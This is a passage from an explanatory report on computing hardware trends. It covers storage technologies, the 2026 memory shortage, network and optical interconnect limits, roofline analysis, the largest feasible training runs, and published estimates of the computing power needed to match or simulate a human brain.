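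Deeper holes are harder to etch straight, current weakens through longer columns of cells, and stress in the films bends the wafer. The flash makers Kioxia and SanDisk therefore propose bonding several finished wafers together, which 鉅亨網 describes as a route to more than 1,000 layers. That would be about a 3-fold gain, or nearly 4-fold with a fifth bit per cell. Prices would improve less, because the cost of a chip made from three memory wafers includes all three.

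Bandwidth could grow much faster. Samsung plans to sample a stacked flash product in 2028 with seven times the read bandwidth of ordinary flash. SanDisk is developing high-bandwidth flash, which has wide connections like HBM's, and is targeting 1.6 terabytes per second from a 512-gigabyte stack. That is nearly 60 times the bandwidth of the fastest ordinary flash drives, which deliver about 0.028 terabytes per second. One stack would match the bandwidth of the 350-terabyte flash array in the 2020 LessWrong example. High-bandwidth flash would suit model weights, which a processor reads constantly and seldom changes. It couldn't replace DRAM for everything else, because flash wears out too quickly and takes too long to start delivering data.

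### Disks, tape and archives

A hard disk stores a bit in the magnetic direction of a patch of tiny grains. Thermal motion can flip a grain if the energy barrier between its two directions is too low, just as it can carry electrons over the barrier in a transistor. Keeping data for ten years requires a barrier of about 60 kT, and the barrier shrinks with the volume of the grain. Engineers can use a material that resists flipping more strongly, but then the write head's magnetic field is too weak to flip the grains.

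Heat-assisted recording gets round this with a laser that heats a spot a few tens of nanometres wide to more than 400 °C for about a nanosecond. The field can set the spot's magnetic direction while it is hot, and the direction becomes fixed as it cools. Seagate began selling drives of 30 terabytes and more with this method in 2024, years later than it had planned. The largest drives held 10 terabytes in 2015 and 36 in 2025. Seagate and Western Digital both aim for about 100 around 2030, which would be 2.8 times the 2025 capacity.

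Disks have gained hardly any speed. A drive reads about 280 megabytes per second, so reading 36 terabytes takes a day and a half, and reading 100 terabytes at the same speed would take four days. But disks have become much cheaper per byte. The backup company Backblaze paid about 11 cents per gigabyte in 2009 and 1.4 cents in 2022, a nearly 5-fold drop per decade.

Tape has more room to improve than disk because its bits are much larger. A cartridge in the standard LTO format held 6 terabytes in 2015 and 30 terabytes in 2025. In 2020, IBM and Fujifilm demonstrated a recording density that would fit 580 terabytes on a cartridge. But a tape drive can take a minute or more to wind to the right place, so tape is useful mainly for backups and archives.

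DNA and glass storage are still at the demonstration stage. Microsoft and the University of Washington stored 200 megabytes in DNA and read them back. Their automated machine later took 21 hours to write and read the word "hello". Microsoft has also used lasers to write a 76-gigabyte copy of the film *Superman* into glass. Both materials could preserve data for a very long time, but neither is likely to hold a computer's working data by the mid-2030s.

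### The shortage of 2026

AI companies' demand for HBM led memory makers to move production away from ordinary DRAM. HBM needs about twice as much silicon per gigabyte, so the shift reduced the total amount of memory they could make. In March 2026 Chey Tae-won, chairman of SK Hynix's parent group, said that wafer supply was more than 20% below demand and that adding capacity takes at least four to five years, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030* (2026).

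With supply nearly fixed, prices rose. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports that worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year before, although the number of bits sold had grown only about 4%. The average bit therefore cost about 4.5 times as much. The contract price of a 16-gigabit chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, or $24 a gigabyte. Patel and colleagues put the price at about $3 a gigabyte when such chips were new and about $3 again in 2024. So the price of DRAM showed no lasting fall over eight years and then rose eightfold.

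These prices affect the amount of AI hardware that companies can build. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash will take 47% of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. NVIDIA was reportedly considering stacks of 8 memory dies instead of 12 for its Rubin Ultra processor (IT之家, *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%*, 2026). Each processor would have a third less memory, but the same supply of dies would be enough for 50% more processors.

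SK Hynix says the memory shortage could last through 2030, and it has already sold more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity under long-term agreements (Ganglani, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, 2026). Its chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, told Reuters in July that demand would exceed the company's capacity even beyond 2030 (CNA, *SK Hynix CEO sees worst-ever memory supply shortage in 2027*, 2026), but by late August he expected supply and demand to be better balanced after 2030.

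Kwak has an interest in predicting a long shortage, because he sells memory and customers who expect one sign longer contracts. Factories take so long to build that several more years of tight supply are plausible, but those being paid for now will also open around 2030 whether or not demand is still there. Memory has gone through booms and busts for fifty years. Kwak thinks customised products will soften the next bust, but investors seem less sure. By late October, SK Hynix's shares had fallen by just over half from their mid-year peak on fears that AI spending would slow.

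Any forecast of memory prices therefore depends heavily on its starting date. If DRAM fell from $24 a gigabyte to $3 by 2036, that would be an 8-fold improvement over the decade, but DRAM would still cost the same as in 2024.

### The ten-year factors

The table gives rough estimates of gains by the mid-2030s, based on the trends and plans above. The baseline is 2026 products for capacity and bandwidth, and prices before the shortage for bytes per dollar. The price estimates are the least certain. Bold marks ranges that reach 10-fold.

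| Layer | Capacity | Bandwidth | Bytes per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRAM, per area of chip | 1.2 to 2 | 1 to 2 | about 1 |
| DRAM, per chip | 2 to 4 | 2 to 4 | 1 to 3 |
| HBM, per stack | about 3 | **7 to 12** | 1 to 3 |
| Flash, per package | 3 to 5 | **7 to 60** | 2 to 4 |
| Hard disk, per drive | 3 to 5 | 1 to 2 | 2 to 5 |
| Tape, per cartridge | 5 to 8 | 1 to 2 | 2 to 5 |

No layer of memory or storage improves 10-fold in capacity or in bytes per dollar, and none improves 100-fold on any measure. Flash bandwidth comes closest to 100-fold, but only if SanDisk meets its target, and most of that gain would come from a single change in the wiring.

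## How much faster can networks get, and how much faster would a whole machine be?

By the mid-2030s, the links between processors could plausibly carry about ten times as much data as they do now. A machine with the same number of processors as today might then run a typical AI job 14 to 22 times as fast. Its processors could do arithmetic 20 to 100 times as fast, but they would spend much of their time waiting for data.

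### Links inside a rack and between racks

A large AI machine has two networks. One connects the GPUs inside a server or rack so closely that they can share a single calculation. NVIDIA's version is called NVLink. The other network connects servers and racks to each other, usually through Ethernet or a rival standard, InfiniBand, and is several times slower.

The table gives the bandwidth per GPU, adding both directions together. The NVLink figures come mainly from IntuitionLabs' *NVIDIA NVLink* and from NVIDIA. The figures for the slower network are derived from the server specifications in *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) and, for Rubin, from WWT's *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform*.

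| GPU | NVLink (GB/s) | Between servers or racks (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 300 | 12.5 |
| A100 (2020) | 600 | 50 |
| H100 (2022) | 900 | 100 |
| Rubin (2026) | 3,600 | 400 |

NVLink bandwidth per GPU has grown about 22-fold in ten years, from 160 gigabytes per second in the P100 of 2016, the first GPU with NVLink. The slower network grew 32-fold in nine years, which happens to equal the gain in 16-bit arithmetic from the V100 to Rubin. NVIDIA has also increased the number of GPUs that NVLink connects in one group from 8 to 72, so the group's total NVLink bandwidth rose 36-fold between the H100 and Rubin, from 7.2 to 260 terabytes per second.

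Link bandwidth grew much more slowly over a longer period. *AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found that it had grown 1.4-fold every two years over two decades, or about 5-fold a decade. Memory bandwidth grew about 10-fold a decade and peak arithmetic speed about 240-fold. Most of those two decades came before NVLink, which probably explains much of the slower growth in link bandwidth.

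### Faster lanes and more of them

An Ethernet link consists of lanes that each carry a separate stream of data. The Ethernet Alliance (2025), an industry group, lists three ways to speed up a link: add lanes, send more symbols per second on each lane, or put more bits into each symbol. Older lanes used two signal levels to carry one bit per symbol, while faster ones use four levels to carry two. As in a flash cell, each extra bit doubles the number of levels and makes neighbouring levels harder to tell apart.

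The 32-fold gain between racks came from making each lane 8 times as fast and using 4 times as many. The V100's share of its server's network was equivalent to two lanes of 25 gigabits per second, while Rubin has eight lanes of 200.

The next step on the Ethernet roadmap is a link of 3.2 terabits per second, made of eight 400-gigabit lanes. Electronic Design's *2026 Ethernet Forecast* calculates that each lane might need 160 billion symbols per second, even with six signal levels. Each symbol would last about 6 trillionths of a second, in which light travels less than 2 millimetres. At that speed, tiny imperfections in a connector or circuit board start to matter. The standards body planned to begin discussing 400-gigabit lanes only in March 2026 and expected to finish the standard for 200-gigabit lanes late that year.

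Lanes might therefore get two to four times as fast in ten years. A tenfold gain in bandwidth would also require 2.5 to 5 times as many lanes, which take up space and use energy.

### What optics inside the package would change

Copper weakens a signal more at higher speeds. Kohli and Teissier (2026), in *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter*, estimate that at 200 gigabits per second, less than 1% of the signal's power reaches a socket at the edge of the processor's circuit board. The electronics have to correct for this loss, so sending each bit to the socket takes about 3.5 picojoules. An optical module in the socket then uses about 10 picojoules more per bit to turn the signal into light and back.

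Co-packaged optics moves this conversion into the same package as the processor or switch chip, so the electrical signal travels a much shorter distance. Kohli and Teissier's estimates for the whole link are:

| Link | Picojoules per bit |
|---|---|
| Copper cable, up to about 1 metre | 5 |
| Optical module in a socket | 13.5 |
| The same module without its own correction circuits | 10 |
| Co-packaged optics from NVIDIA and Broadcom | about 8 |
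| Co-packaged surface-emitting lasers, about 100 Gb/s per lane | about 2, expected |
| The same kind of laser at 32 Gb/s per lane | about 0.75, estimated |

Removing the module's correction circuits halves the module's power use, as the Ethernet Alliance also reports. But the processor then has to do more of the correction, so the whole link uses only about a quarter less power.

The most efficient design uses many slow lanes instead of a few fast ones. Slower signals are easier to distinguish from noise, so the link needs less light and can omit most of its correction circuits. Kohli and Teissier's lowest figure may be optimistic, because it is a projection and they favour surface-emitting lasers.

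Today's co-packaged optics uses less energy than a separate optical module but more than a short copper cable, which is a good reason to keep copper inside racks. NVIDIA's Rubin rack has 5,000 copper cables totaling more than two miles, according to *With Groq 3 LPX, Nvidia adds dedicated inference hardware to its platform* (The Decoder, 2026). Huang has promised NVLink over both copper and co-packaged optics for the company's Feynman generation of chips, planned for 2028 (*Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs*, Tom's Hardware, 2026).

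Energy per bit will matter more as traffic grows. Rubin's 3,600 gigabytes per second is 29 trillion bits per second. At 5 picojoules per bit, moving that data takes 144 watts, or 6% of Rubin's 2,300-watt rating. Repeating the past decade's 22-fold gain at the same energy per bit would take more than 3,000 watts, more than the whole processor's current rating. A 10-fold gain at 2 picojoules per bit would take about 580 watts, which looks manageable for a larger processor.

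There are obstacles besides energy. Yi and Wilkerson (2026), in *3D optoelectronics and co-packaged optics*, argue that heat, packaging and ease of repair will decide how widely companies adopt the technology. A technician can unplug a broken module, but a fault inside a package may mean replacing an expensive chip. Reliability matters a great deal in training because a network error can force the machine to restart from its last saved copy of the model. In an encouraging early result, Kohli and Teissier report that Meta and Broadcom ran co-packaged links for more than a million device-hours with no interruption of the light signal.

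### NVIDIA's plans

The bandwidth of one NVIDIA rack should rise from about 130 terabytes per second in the B200's generation to more than 1,000 in the Feynman generation, according to Chen (2026), *Nvidia CPO roadmap positions TSMC COUPE for next AI infrastructure wave*. Part of this gain comes from putting more GPUs in each rack. NVIDIA plans to put 144 in its new rack design, Kyber, so 1,000 terabytes per second would be about 7 per GPU, twice Rubin's figure. Optical links would also let NVLink connect up to 1,152 GPUs across eight racks.

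Nvidia's 2028 roadmap includes an Ethernet switch for the network between racks that handles 204 terabits per second (Ohara, 2026, *「銅配線はまだ重要か？ 答えはYesだ」 NVIDIA CEOジェンスンが語った2028年ロードマップとNVLink 8の衝撃*). That is enough for about 128 ports at 1.6 terabits per second each.

NVIDIA has already missed one of these targets. Kyber was due in 2027, but SemiAnalysis reports that problems with the large circuit board connecting its parts have delayed it to 2028 (James, 2026, *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*). NVIDIA has also shown a prototype that puts optics directly on the silicon layer beneath the processor, which it intends to use in systems after 2028 (Rojas, 2026, *Nvidia unveils optical interposer chip prototype for future AI servers*). A 10-fold gain per processor by the mid-2030s allows for some delays, because it would be less than half the past decade's gain.

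### What light and glass allow

Latency has much less room to improve than bandwidth. Light in a glass fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres per second, or 20 centimetres per nanosecond. Kohli and Teissier give 30 metres as the upper end of the usual size for a tightly connected group of GPUs. Crossing that distance takes

30 m ÷ 200,000,000 m/s = 150 nanoseconds

in one direction. An InfiniBand message now takes about 1,000 nanoseconds. Even perfect electronics could therefore make a message over 30 metres only about 7 times as fast. Hollow fibres, in which light travels mostly through air, would reduce the 150 nanoseconds by about a third.

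A fibre's capacity also has a limit, but it is far away. Claude Shannon's formula for the capacity of a noisy channel, applied to light with two polarisations, is

C = 2 × B × log₂(1 + S/N)

B is the range of frequencies in use, and S/N is the ratio of signal power to noise power. With a frequency range of 10 trillion hertz and a signal 100 times as strong as the noise, the capacity is 2 × 10^13 × 6.7, or about 130 trillion bits per second. Ten times the signal power would raise capacity by only half if noise were the only problem, and the gain is smaller in practice because intense light changes how the glass refracts it, which distorts the signal.

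A fibre that carries a single 200-gigabit lane is using less than one six-hundredth of this figure. Engineers can also send several colours of light through one fibre or install more fibres. The electronics at the ends will limit datacentre networks long before the fibre does.

### The roofline rule

To estimate how long a task takes, engineers compare the time needed for arithmetic with the time needed to move data. If the machine can do both at once, the task takes the longer of the two:

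time = max(operations ÷ operations per second, bytes moved ÷ bytes per second)

This is the roofline rule, named after the shape of its graph. Which term is larger depends on the task's arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it does per byte moved. The H100 can do 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations and read 3.35 trillion bytes each second, so a task needs about 600 operations per byte to keep the arithmetic units busy. For Rubin, a task training in 4-bit arithmetic needs about 1,600 operations per byte, based on the figures in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*. This is about 800 operations per number, since a byte holds two 4-bit numbers.

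Only large matrices meet this requirement. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes n³ multiplications and as many additions, but the chip has to read or write only 3n² numbers, so it does 2n/3 operations per number. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that the H100 needs matrices about 900 numbers wide.

Suppose arithmetic becomes 100 times as fast, memory bandwidth grows 8-fold and network bandwidth grows 10-fold. The table applies the rule to two invented tasks that each take 100 seconds today.

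| Task | Arithmetic | Memory | Network | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited by arithmetic, today | 100 s | 20 s | 20 s | 100 s |
| Same task, new machine | 1 s | 2.5 s | 2 s | 2.5 s |
| Limited by memory, today | 10 s | 100 s | 20 s | 100 s |
| Same task, new machine | 0.1 s | 12.5 s | 2 s | 12.5 s |

The memory-limited task becomes only 8 times as fast. The arithmetic-limited task becomes 40 times as fast, because memory replaces arithmetic as its bottleneck. It would become 100 times as fast only if it now spent no more than 8 seconds on memory access and 10 on the network. Real machines also can't fully overlap arithmetic, memory access and communication. If the arithmetic-limited task did them one after another, its running time would fall from 140 seconds to 5.5, a 25-fold gain.

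Generating text for a single user is a typical memory-limited task, because the processor does just one multiplication and one addition with each weight it reads. Gholami and colleagues compared two language models that were about the same size and needed about the same number of operations. GPT-2, which generates words one at a time, took much longer than BERT, which processes a whole text at once.

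Reading the weights once for many users reduces the problem. With 8-bit weights, an H100 needs about 300 simultaneous users to keep its arithmetic units busy. The hypothetical machine's ratio of arithmetic speed to memory speed is 100 ÷ 8 = 12.5 times higher, so it would need about 3,700 users. In practice it would need more, because the processor also has to read separate data about each user's conversation.

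Most AI systems do a mixture of both kinds of work. Ohara describes a 2021 analysis by NVIDIA which predicted that limited memory bandwidth would account for 28% to 30% of the running time of AI programs on future GPUs. If 30% of a job's time gains 8-fold and the other 70% gains 100-fold, the new running time is

0.3 ÷ 8 + 0.7 ÷ 100 = 0.0445

of the old one, a gain of about 22-fold. If arithmetic gained only 20-fold, the job would still run about 14 times as fast. A very large gain in arithmetic is therefore worth much less to the whole machine than it appears. The same analysis found that scientific programs would gain only about 5% from unlimited memory bandwidth, so these results don't apply to every kind of work.

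Chipmakers can also choose a different balance between arithmetic and memory bandwidth. From the A100 to the B200, NVIDIA increased 16-bit arithmetic about 7-fold and memory bandwidth about 4-fold, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). The chip designer Groq, by contrast, uses on-chip SRAM instead of HBM and gets about 80 terabytes per second, nearly four times Rubin's memory bandwidth. But each Groq chip holds only hundreds of megabytes, so a large model has to be spread over many chips, and the bottleneck moves from memory to the network.

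### How large can a training run get?

Adding processors to a training run eventually stops helping. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph studied this with a simplified language model and a simulator that searches for the fastest way to divide the work. GPUs can split the work by text, by slices of a matrix, by layers of the model, or by "experts", parts of the model that each process only some of the words.

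The problem with splitting a computation into smaller pieces is that arithmetic shrinks faster than communication. A GPU's share of a matrix multiplication can be represented as a cube whose volume is the amount of arithmetic and whose surface area is the amount of data moved. If developers spread the same work over eight times as many GPUs, each cube is half as wide, so each GPU does an eighth of the arithmetic but moves a quarter of the data.

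Developers can counter this with larger batches, where a batch is the text a model processes between updates of its weights. But beyond a certain size, a larger batch barely improves the update, so the extra arithmetic is mostly wasted.

In the simulator, a three-month training run on H100s can reach about 2 × 10^28 FLOP before the GPUs fall below 80% of the utilisation that a single GPU could sustain. The largest run at the time used about a hundredth of that compute. A company could do a larger run by accepting lower utilisation, but latency makes three-month runs above about 2 × 10^31 FLOP impossible.

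The calculation of the latency limit assumes a model with 100 layers, batches of 4 million tokens (words or pieces of words), and 20 tokens of training text per parameter (weight).

- Each layer needs four matrix multiplications in sequence, two on the way forward through the model and two on the way back. Each takes at least 9 microseconds, including communication.
- One batch therefore takes at least 4 × 100 × 9 microseconds, or 3.6 milliseconds.
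- Three months is 7.8 million seconds, enough for 2.2 billion batches, or 8.6 × 10^15 tokens.
- With 20 tokens per parameter, the model can have at most 4.3 × 10^14 parameters.
- Training takes 6 operations per parameter per token, which comes to 2.2 × 10^31 FLOP.

Better networks would raise the limit on efficient training, but mainly if bandwidth and latency improved together. These are the simulated limits for models that use all their parameters for every token:

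| Hardware | Largest efficient run (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| H100 servers with InfiniBand | 2 × 10^28 |
| The same, with a tenth of the latency | 1 × 10^29 |
| NVLink bandwidth between all GPUs | 4 × 10^29 |
| NVLink bandwidth and a tenth of the latency | 5 × 10^31 |

Reducing latency alone raises the limit 5-fold and extending NVLink alone raises it 20-fold, but doing both raises it 2,500-fold. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call the combination perhaps unrealistically optimistic, and they expect better hardware to raise the limit at most 100-fold. A tenfold cut in latency would be hard because, over 30 metres, the speed of light limits the improvement for a single message to about 7-fold.

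The batch size is the most uncertain assumption. In the main results, it grows slowly as models get larger. If it instead grows at the faster rate DeepSeek reported for its own models, the limit on efficient training rises by five orders of magnitude, to 3 × 10^33 FLOP, though Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider this rather optimistic. They ignore hardware failures, which makes all their limits somewhat too high.

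The figure of 2 × 10^28 FLOP is already out of date, because it assumes that NVLink connects only eight GPUs. Putting racks of 72 Rubins into the paper's simplified formula gives a bandwidth limit of about 6 × 10^31 FLOP, though latency would start to reduce utilisation earlier, at about 3 × 10^30. The paper's simulation with NVLink everywhere gave a lower figure, 4 × 10^29, so the limit for current hardware is probably between these two. If the largest training runs kept growing 4.2-fold a year from their 2024 size, they would reach 10^30 FLOP around 2031. A run that large would cost more than a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices, so funding may well limit training runs before bandwidth does.

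### Better chips and more chips

Companies have made their machines faster mostly by spending more. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, collected data on 500 machines from 2019 to 2025 and fitted trends to those that were among the ten fastest when they started operating. The last column shows how much each quantity would change over ten years at the same rate.

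| Quantity | Growth per year | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed of the whole machine | 2.5-fold | about 9,500-fold |
| Number of chips | 1.6-fold | about 110-fold |
| Speed per chip | 1.6-fold | about 110-fold |
| Power | 2.0-fold | about 1,000-fold |
| Hardware cost | 1.9-fold | about 600-fold |
| Speed per watt | 1.34-fold | about 19-fold |

Speed per dollar has grown about 16-fold over ten years, calculated by dividing the growth in speed by the growth in cost. Growth in a machine's total speed has been far above the 10-to-100-fold range, and growth in its speed per chip slightly above it, while growth in its speed per dollar and per watt has been near the bottom of the range. Better chips provided nearly all of the gain per watt, because datacentres already wasted little power on cooling and other overheads.

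The data cover only 10% to 20% of the world's AI computing capacity. The speeds are also theoretical peaks, so if memory and networks improve more slowly than arithmetic, the useful gains are smaller than those in the table.

Much of the growth came from building bigger machines. At the start of the period, in 2019, the fastest was Summit, a US government machine with 27,648 V100s. In March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 H100s and H200s. Colossus was over 50 times as fast as Summit, but it used 23 times as much power and its hardware cost about 35 times as much, so its speed per dollar was less than twice Summit's. This comparison probably understates the trend, because Summit was unusually large for its time and public projects often get bigger discounts.

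If the trends continued, the leading machine in 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and do 2 × 10^22 16-bit operations per second. It would need 9 gigawatts, about the output of nine nuclear reactors. Pilz and colleagues expect power to be the main constraint and suggest that companies may divide training runs between several sites, although the longer distances would add latency. At 40% utilisation, such a machine would do about 6 × 10^28 FLOP in three months. This is three times the limit that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated for H100 servers, but well below the likely limit for Rubin racks.

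## How much computing would it take to match or copy a human brain?

With the right software, which nobody has, a computer could probably match a human brain at about 10^15 operations per second, a quarter of what one Rubin GPU can do in 16-bit arithmetic. Simulating the brain's parts usually takes more computing, with estimates up to 10^43 operations per second, depending on how small the parts are.

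Simulating every neuron in a brain could take far more computing than running a program that gets the same results by its own methods. There is a similar gap with computer chips. A 4-bit multiplier has about 370 transistors, and a program that tracked the voltage at every one would need thousands of operations to reproduce one multiplication, which any processor can do in a single operation.

### Counting signals

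The brain has roughly 10^11 neurons. Each one collects signals on branches called dendrites, and if the combined signal is strong enough, the neuron fires an electrical pulse, or spike. The spike travels down a fibre called an axon to the synapses, where it releases chemicals that make the next neurons more or less likely to fire.

Joseph Carlsmith used this picture for a widely cited estimate, summarised in Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020). He trained in philosophy and consulted more than 30 experts. He looked for a speed that would be enough for every task a brain can do, which may be higher than the minimum. He compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows that so many bricks are enough, though a better design might need fewer.

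Carlsmith gives most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method. A process inside a cell can affect what a person does only if it changes the signals that the cell sends to other cells, so a model that reproduces those signals can leave out most of the cell's chemistry. He multiplies three numbers:

- 10^14 to 10^15 synapses;
- 0.1 to 1 spikes arriving at each synapse per second;
- 1 to 100 operations for each arriving spike.

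Matching a human brain would take an estimated 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. One operation is enough to add a synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's total, but the estimate allows for up to 100 times as many in case the process is more complicated.

The computer also has to work out when each neuron fires. Carlsmith allows 100 to 1,000,000 operations per second for each of the 10^11 neurons, which again gives a total of 10^13 to 10^17. The upper figure per neuron is roughly what the Hodgkin–Huxley model needs. This model is a set of equations for the electric currents through a neuron's membrane. Advancing it by a tenth of a millisecond takes 120 operations, so each simulated second takes 1.2 million. Carlsmith expects many computational neuroscientists to consider this much detail unnecessary.

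The estimate depends heavily on the assumed firing rate. Several older estimates assumed 100 or 200 spikes per second. At 100 per second, the synapses alone would require 10^16 to 10^19 FLOP/s. Carlsmith's lower rate seems more plausible as an average because most neurons are quiet most of the time.

The computing needed for learning is harder to estimate because nobody knows exactly how the brain learns. Carlsmith thinks it probably fits within the same range, partly because many of the changes behind learning are slower than spikes. Neurons also influence each other through electric fields and slow chemical signals, and other cells in the brain send signals too. Carlsmith expects these processes to add little to the total because they are slower, less precise or less common than spikes, though he doesn't deny that they matter.

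The requirement could be above 10^17 if the whole brain needed the precision of neurons in an owl's auditory system, which detect timing differences of less than ten microseconds, because a model would then have to update much more often. It could also be below 10^13. Neurons are noisy and often redundant, and evolution couldn't redesign the brain from scratch, so a program might not need to model each neuron. Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower figures stronger, but researchers still can't reliably measure how a neuron turns its inputs into outputs in a living animal, so either could be right.

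### Checks from vision, energy and communication

An older method starts with a piece of the brain whose job engineers can partly do already. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, compared the retina with robot vision programs. He estimated that the retina detects edges and motion at a million points, ten times a second, and that a program needs about 100 instructions for each detection:

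100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 10^9 instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so the whole brain would need about 10^14.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, had specialized chips that did the work of a general-purpose computer running 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support, because a third or a three-hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

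Besides detecting edges and motion, the retina also adapts to changes in light and anticipates where moving objects will go. Carlsmith tentatively estimates that neural networks that predict the retina's output need about 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina alone, at least 10,000 times as much as Moravec's programs. Some of that computing is probably unnecessary, since nobody designed the networks to use as few operations as possible.

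Carlsmith also estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from image recognition. An efficient network takes about 10^9 operations to classify an image, and people can recognise about ten images a second, so matching that rate takes 10^10 FLOP/s. Carlsmith assumed that a fully human-level classifier would need 100 times as much, and that the task uses 1% of the visual cortex. The visual cortex contains 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, so the whole brain would correspond to 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. Carlsmith calls the assumed percentages and multipliers "very made-up", and more extreme choices give results from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

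His third method starts from the brain's power consumption of about 20 watts. At body temperature, the Landauer limit allows at most 7 × 10^21 bit erasures a second on 20 watts. If each operation erased 8 bits, the maximum would be about 10^21 FLOP/s. A computer could need more than this, because the brain might do useful work without erasing bits, and a computer might need many operations to imitate it. Carlsmith still thinks the true requirement is unlikely to be higher, partly because several experts were confident that the number of bits the brain erases is far greater than the number of operations a computer would need.

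The last method compares communication instead of arithmetic. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* uses traversed edges per second (TEPS), a measure of how fast a supercomputer can follow links through a large random network. If a spike crossing a synapse counts as one traversed edge, the brain's figure is

(1.8 to 3.2) × 10^14 synapses × 0.1 to 2 spikes per second = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS

The best supercomputer of 2014 reached 0.23 × 10^14 traversed edges per second (TEPS), already within the range estimated for the brain. Eight top supercomputers had about 500 to 600 FLOP/s per TEPS. At that ratio, the brain would correspond to 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

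The conversion from communication to arithmetic is the weak step, because it depends on how engineers balanced the two in those machines, not on anything in the brain. Computers' arithmetic capacity has since grown much faster than their communication capacity, so modern machines would probably give a higher figure for the same brain. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, instead judged that the brain communicates no better than a single V100 GPU, which would suggest 10^14 FLOP/s or less.

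| Method | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|
| Spikes and synapses (mechanistic) | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Moravec's retina figure, with a range of scaling factors | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Neural networks that predict the retina's output | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Image recognition | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Energy limit, 8-bit operations | at most about 10^21 |
| Communication, compared with a V100 | 10^14 or less |
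| Communication, converted from TEPS | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10^21. The mechanistic and TEPS estimates both multiply the number of synapses by firing rates, so the overlap between the methods is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. If neurons fire more often than Carlsmith thinks, both estimates are too low.

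These figures are for running a finished system, and training one takes far more computing. They also leave out memory. Moravec assumed one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses, or 100 terabytes, which would fill about 1,600 HBM4 stacks of 64 gigabytes each. So even if one chip could do enough arithmetic for a brain, holding the data could still take hundreds of chips. Together, those chips could do more arithmetic than one brain needs, so they could run many copies of the same system at once.

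### Simulating the brain's parts

A simulation needs more computing power as its parts get smaller, because there are more of them and they change faster. In 1998, Moravec thought his figure, which works out to 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, was probably too low to simulate real neurons. He meant the figure for efficient programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

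The table shows how much computing it would take to simulate a whole human brain in real time at different levels of detail. The first three rows are calculated from the neuron and synapse counts above. In the fourth, a deep neural network imitates each neuron, as in a model by Beniaguev and colleagues (2020). The neuroscientist Henry Markram gave the fifth figure in a 2018 video, and Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the last in 2008.

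| What the computer simulates | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Each arriving spike, with one operation | 10^13 to 10^15 |
| Electric currents in each neuron (Hodgkin–Huxley) | about 10^17 |
| Every synapse, updated every millisecond with one operation | 10^17 to 10^18 |
| Each neuron, imitated by a deep neural network | about 10^21 |
| Molecules | 4 × 10^29 |
| The random behaviour of single molecules | 10^43 |

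The first and third rows describe the same synapses and differ only in when the program does its work. One program computes when a spike arrives, while the other computes a thousand times a second whether or not anything has happened. The second approach takes 1,000 to 10,000 times as much computing, so a figure for "simulating the brain" means little without both the level of detail and the method.

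The last two rows are out of reach for any foreseeable computer. Markram's molecular simulation would need about 85 trillion watts, several times as much power as humanity uses, even if ordinary chips doing 4-bit arithmetic reached Ho and colleagues' median estimate of their maximum energy efficiency. Running 10^43 operations per second would take more than 100,000 times the power of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, even if each operation erased only one bit at the Landauer limit.

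Nobody knows which level is detailed enough to reproduce a particular person's behaviour. If Carlsmith is right that only signals between cells matter, one of the first three could be enough. But a researcher who wants to know how a drug affects a neuron needs a model that includes the chemistry, even if a much simpler one would behave the same way.

AI Impacts' TEPS figure can be used here without conversion. AI Impacts describes it as a lower bound on the communication a computer would need to simulate the brain's connections and firing. It doesn't cover communication inside neurons.

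### Dettmers's 10^21

Dettmers estimated in 2015 that the brain does at least 1.075 × 10^21 FLOP/s. He treated each neuron as a small convolutional network, a type of neural network that applies the same filter at many positions in its input. His reason was that dendrites don't just carry signals to the cell body. They can produce spikes of their own, which amplify signals in neighbouring branches. His calculation is

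8.6 × 10^10 × 200 × (10,000 × 5) × (5 × 50 × 5) = 1.075 × 10^21

The factors are:

- 86 billion neurons;
- 200 firings a second;
- 10,000 synapses per neuron, each over 5 time steps;
- 5 branches on each of 50 dendrites, also over 5 time steps.

He considers this a lower bound because it leaves out learning, gene regulation, protein signalling, the shape of the dendrites and the other cells in the brain.

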